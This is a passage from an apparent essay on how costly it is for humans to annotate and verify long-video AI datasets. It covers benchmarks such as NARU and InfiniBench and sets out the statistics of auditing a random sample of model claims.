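Researchers who call human annotation the bottleneck mostly mean for making large datasets. *NARU* (2026), a benchmark for very long Japanese videos, calls relying only on manual annotation "impractically costly and unscalable", because native speakers would have to watch for hours, follow the plot and notice cultural cues. The project instead had a model process the videos in pieces and asked experts to concentrate on the difficult cases. The paper objects to having people do all the work, but its method still depends on their being able to check the result.

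He and colleagues describe a "severe annotation bottleneck" and say the mental effort of following a video grows exponentially with its length. They argue that annotators respond by writing easy questions about short stretches of footage. This is plausible, since even He and colleagues' own questions mostly depend on under three minutes of video.

But they didn't measure effort or record how long people took, so they have no evidence that the growth is exponential. In the part of their benchmark that requires sound, reviewers corrected 3.0% of the answers for videos of 60 to 90 minutes and 3.4% for videos of three hours or more. They acknowledge that the work is too labor-intensive for a large dataset, which is a claim about scale.

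Hu and colleagues give the same reason for building NeMoBench from montages instead of natural long videos. They also tried using AI models in place of human annotators for natural videos, but the models often missed objects and scenes in hour-long recordings.

The long-video training set in *VideoChat3* (2026) has 116,200 rows, produced by describing short segments, checking their quality and combining the descriptions. If checking each row took an hour of viewing, checking them all would take one person about 58 years of full-time work and cost $2.1 million at $18 an hour. That is too much for most university groups but not for a large AI company. The cost could be much lower if many rows concern the same video.

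A fixed dataset is also easier to check than the output of a model being trained with rewards, because the model keeps producing new answers, and each may contain claims that nobody has checked. A detailed human record of a video can be reused to judge many of these answers, but the next one may mention something the record leaves out. It is therefore unrealistic for people to fully check every answer about long videos, even though they could check almost any single answer.

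Leaving people out altogether is risky too. Wang and colleagues had people review machine-written questions about week-long recordings after the questions had passed automatic filters. The reviewers rejected 41.8% and kept only 11.0% unchanged.

### Auditing a random sample

A developer who can't afford to check every claim can check a random sample, as InfiniBench's annotators did. If a share *p* of all claims is false, the chance that 100 randomly chosen claims contain no errors is

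(1 − *p*)^100.

If the overall error rate is 2.95%, the chance of finding no errors in 100 randomly chosen claims is 5%. So if raters check 100 such claims and find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is below about 3%. If they find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7%.

The sample doesn't need to grow with the dataset. For videos averaging 109 minutes, checking 100 claims with three raters and a separate viewing for each claim costs about $9,800, whether the dataset has 10,000 claims or 10 million. Choosing all 100 from a few videos would be cheaper but less reliable, because claims about the same video may share errors. Lowering the limit on the error rate to 1% requires checking 299 claims and finding no errors, which would cost about $29,000.

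An audit doesn't verify claims outside its sample. That may be acceptable for training data, but not for a police officer who has to sign one particular report.

The average error rate can also hide a bad group of claims. Suppose 5% of a model's claims say that something never happened, half of those are false, and all its other claims are true. The overall error rate is 2.5%, and a random sample of 100 claims has about an 8% chance of containing no errors. Checking 100 absence claims separately would almost certainly reveal the problem. Absence claims also take the longest to check, so a developer who leaves them out of the audit to save money may miss the model's worst errors.

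The calculation assumes that raters notice every false claim they check. If they notice only 70%, finding no errors in 100 claims puts the upper bound on the error rate at 4.2% instead of 2.95%. The developer can estimate how many false claims raters miss by adding claims it knows are false to the sample, as with planted events.

Developers could also use random checks directly in training, for example by having people check 1% of a model's claims and multiplying the penalty for each error by 100. The average penalty for a false claim would then be the same as if people had checked every claim. But 99 out of 100 false claims would receive no penalty and the other would receive a huge one, so the model would need many more examples to learn the same thing.
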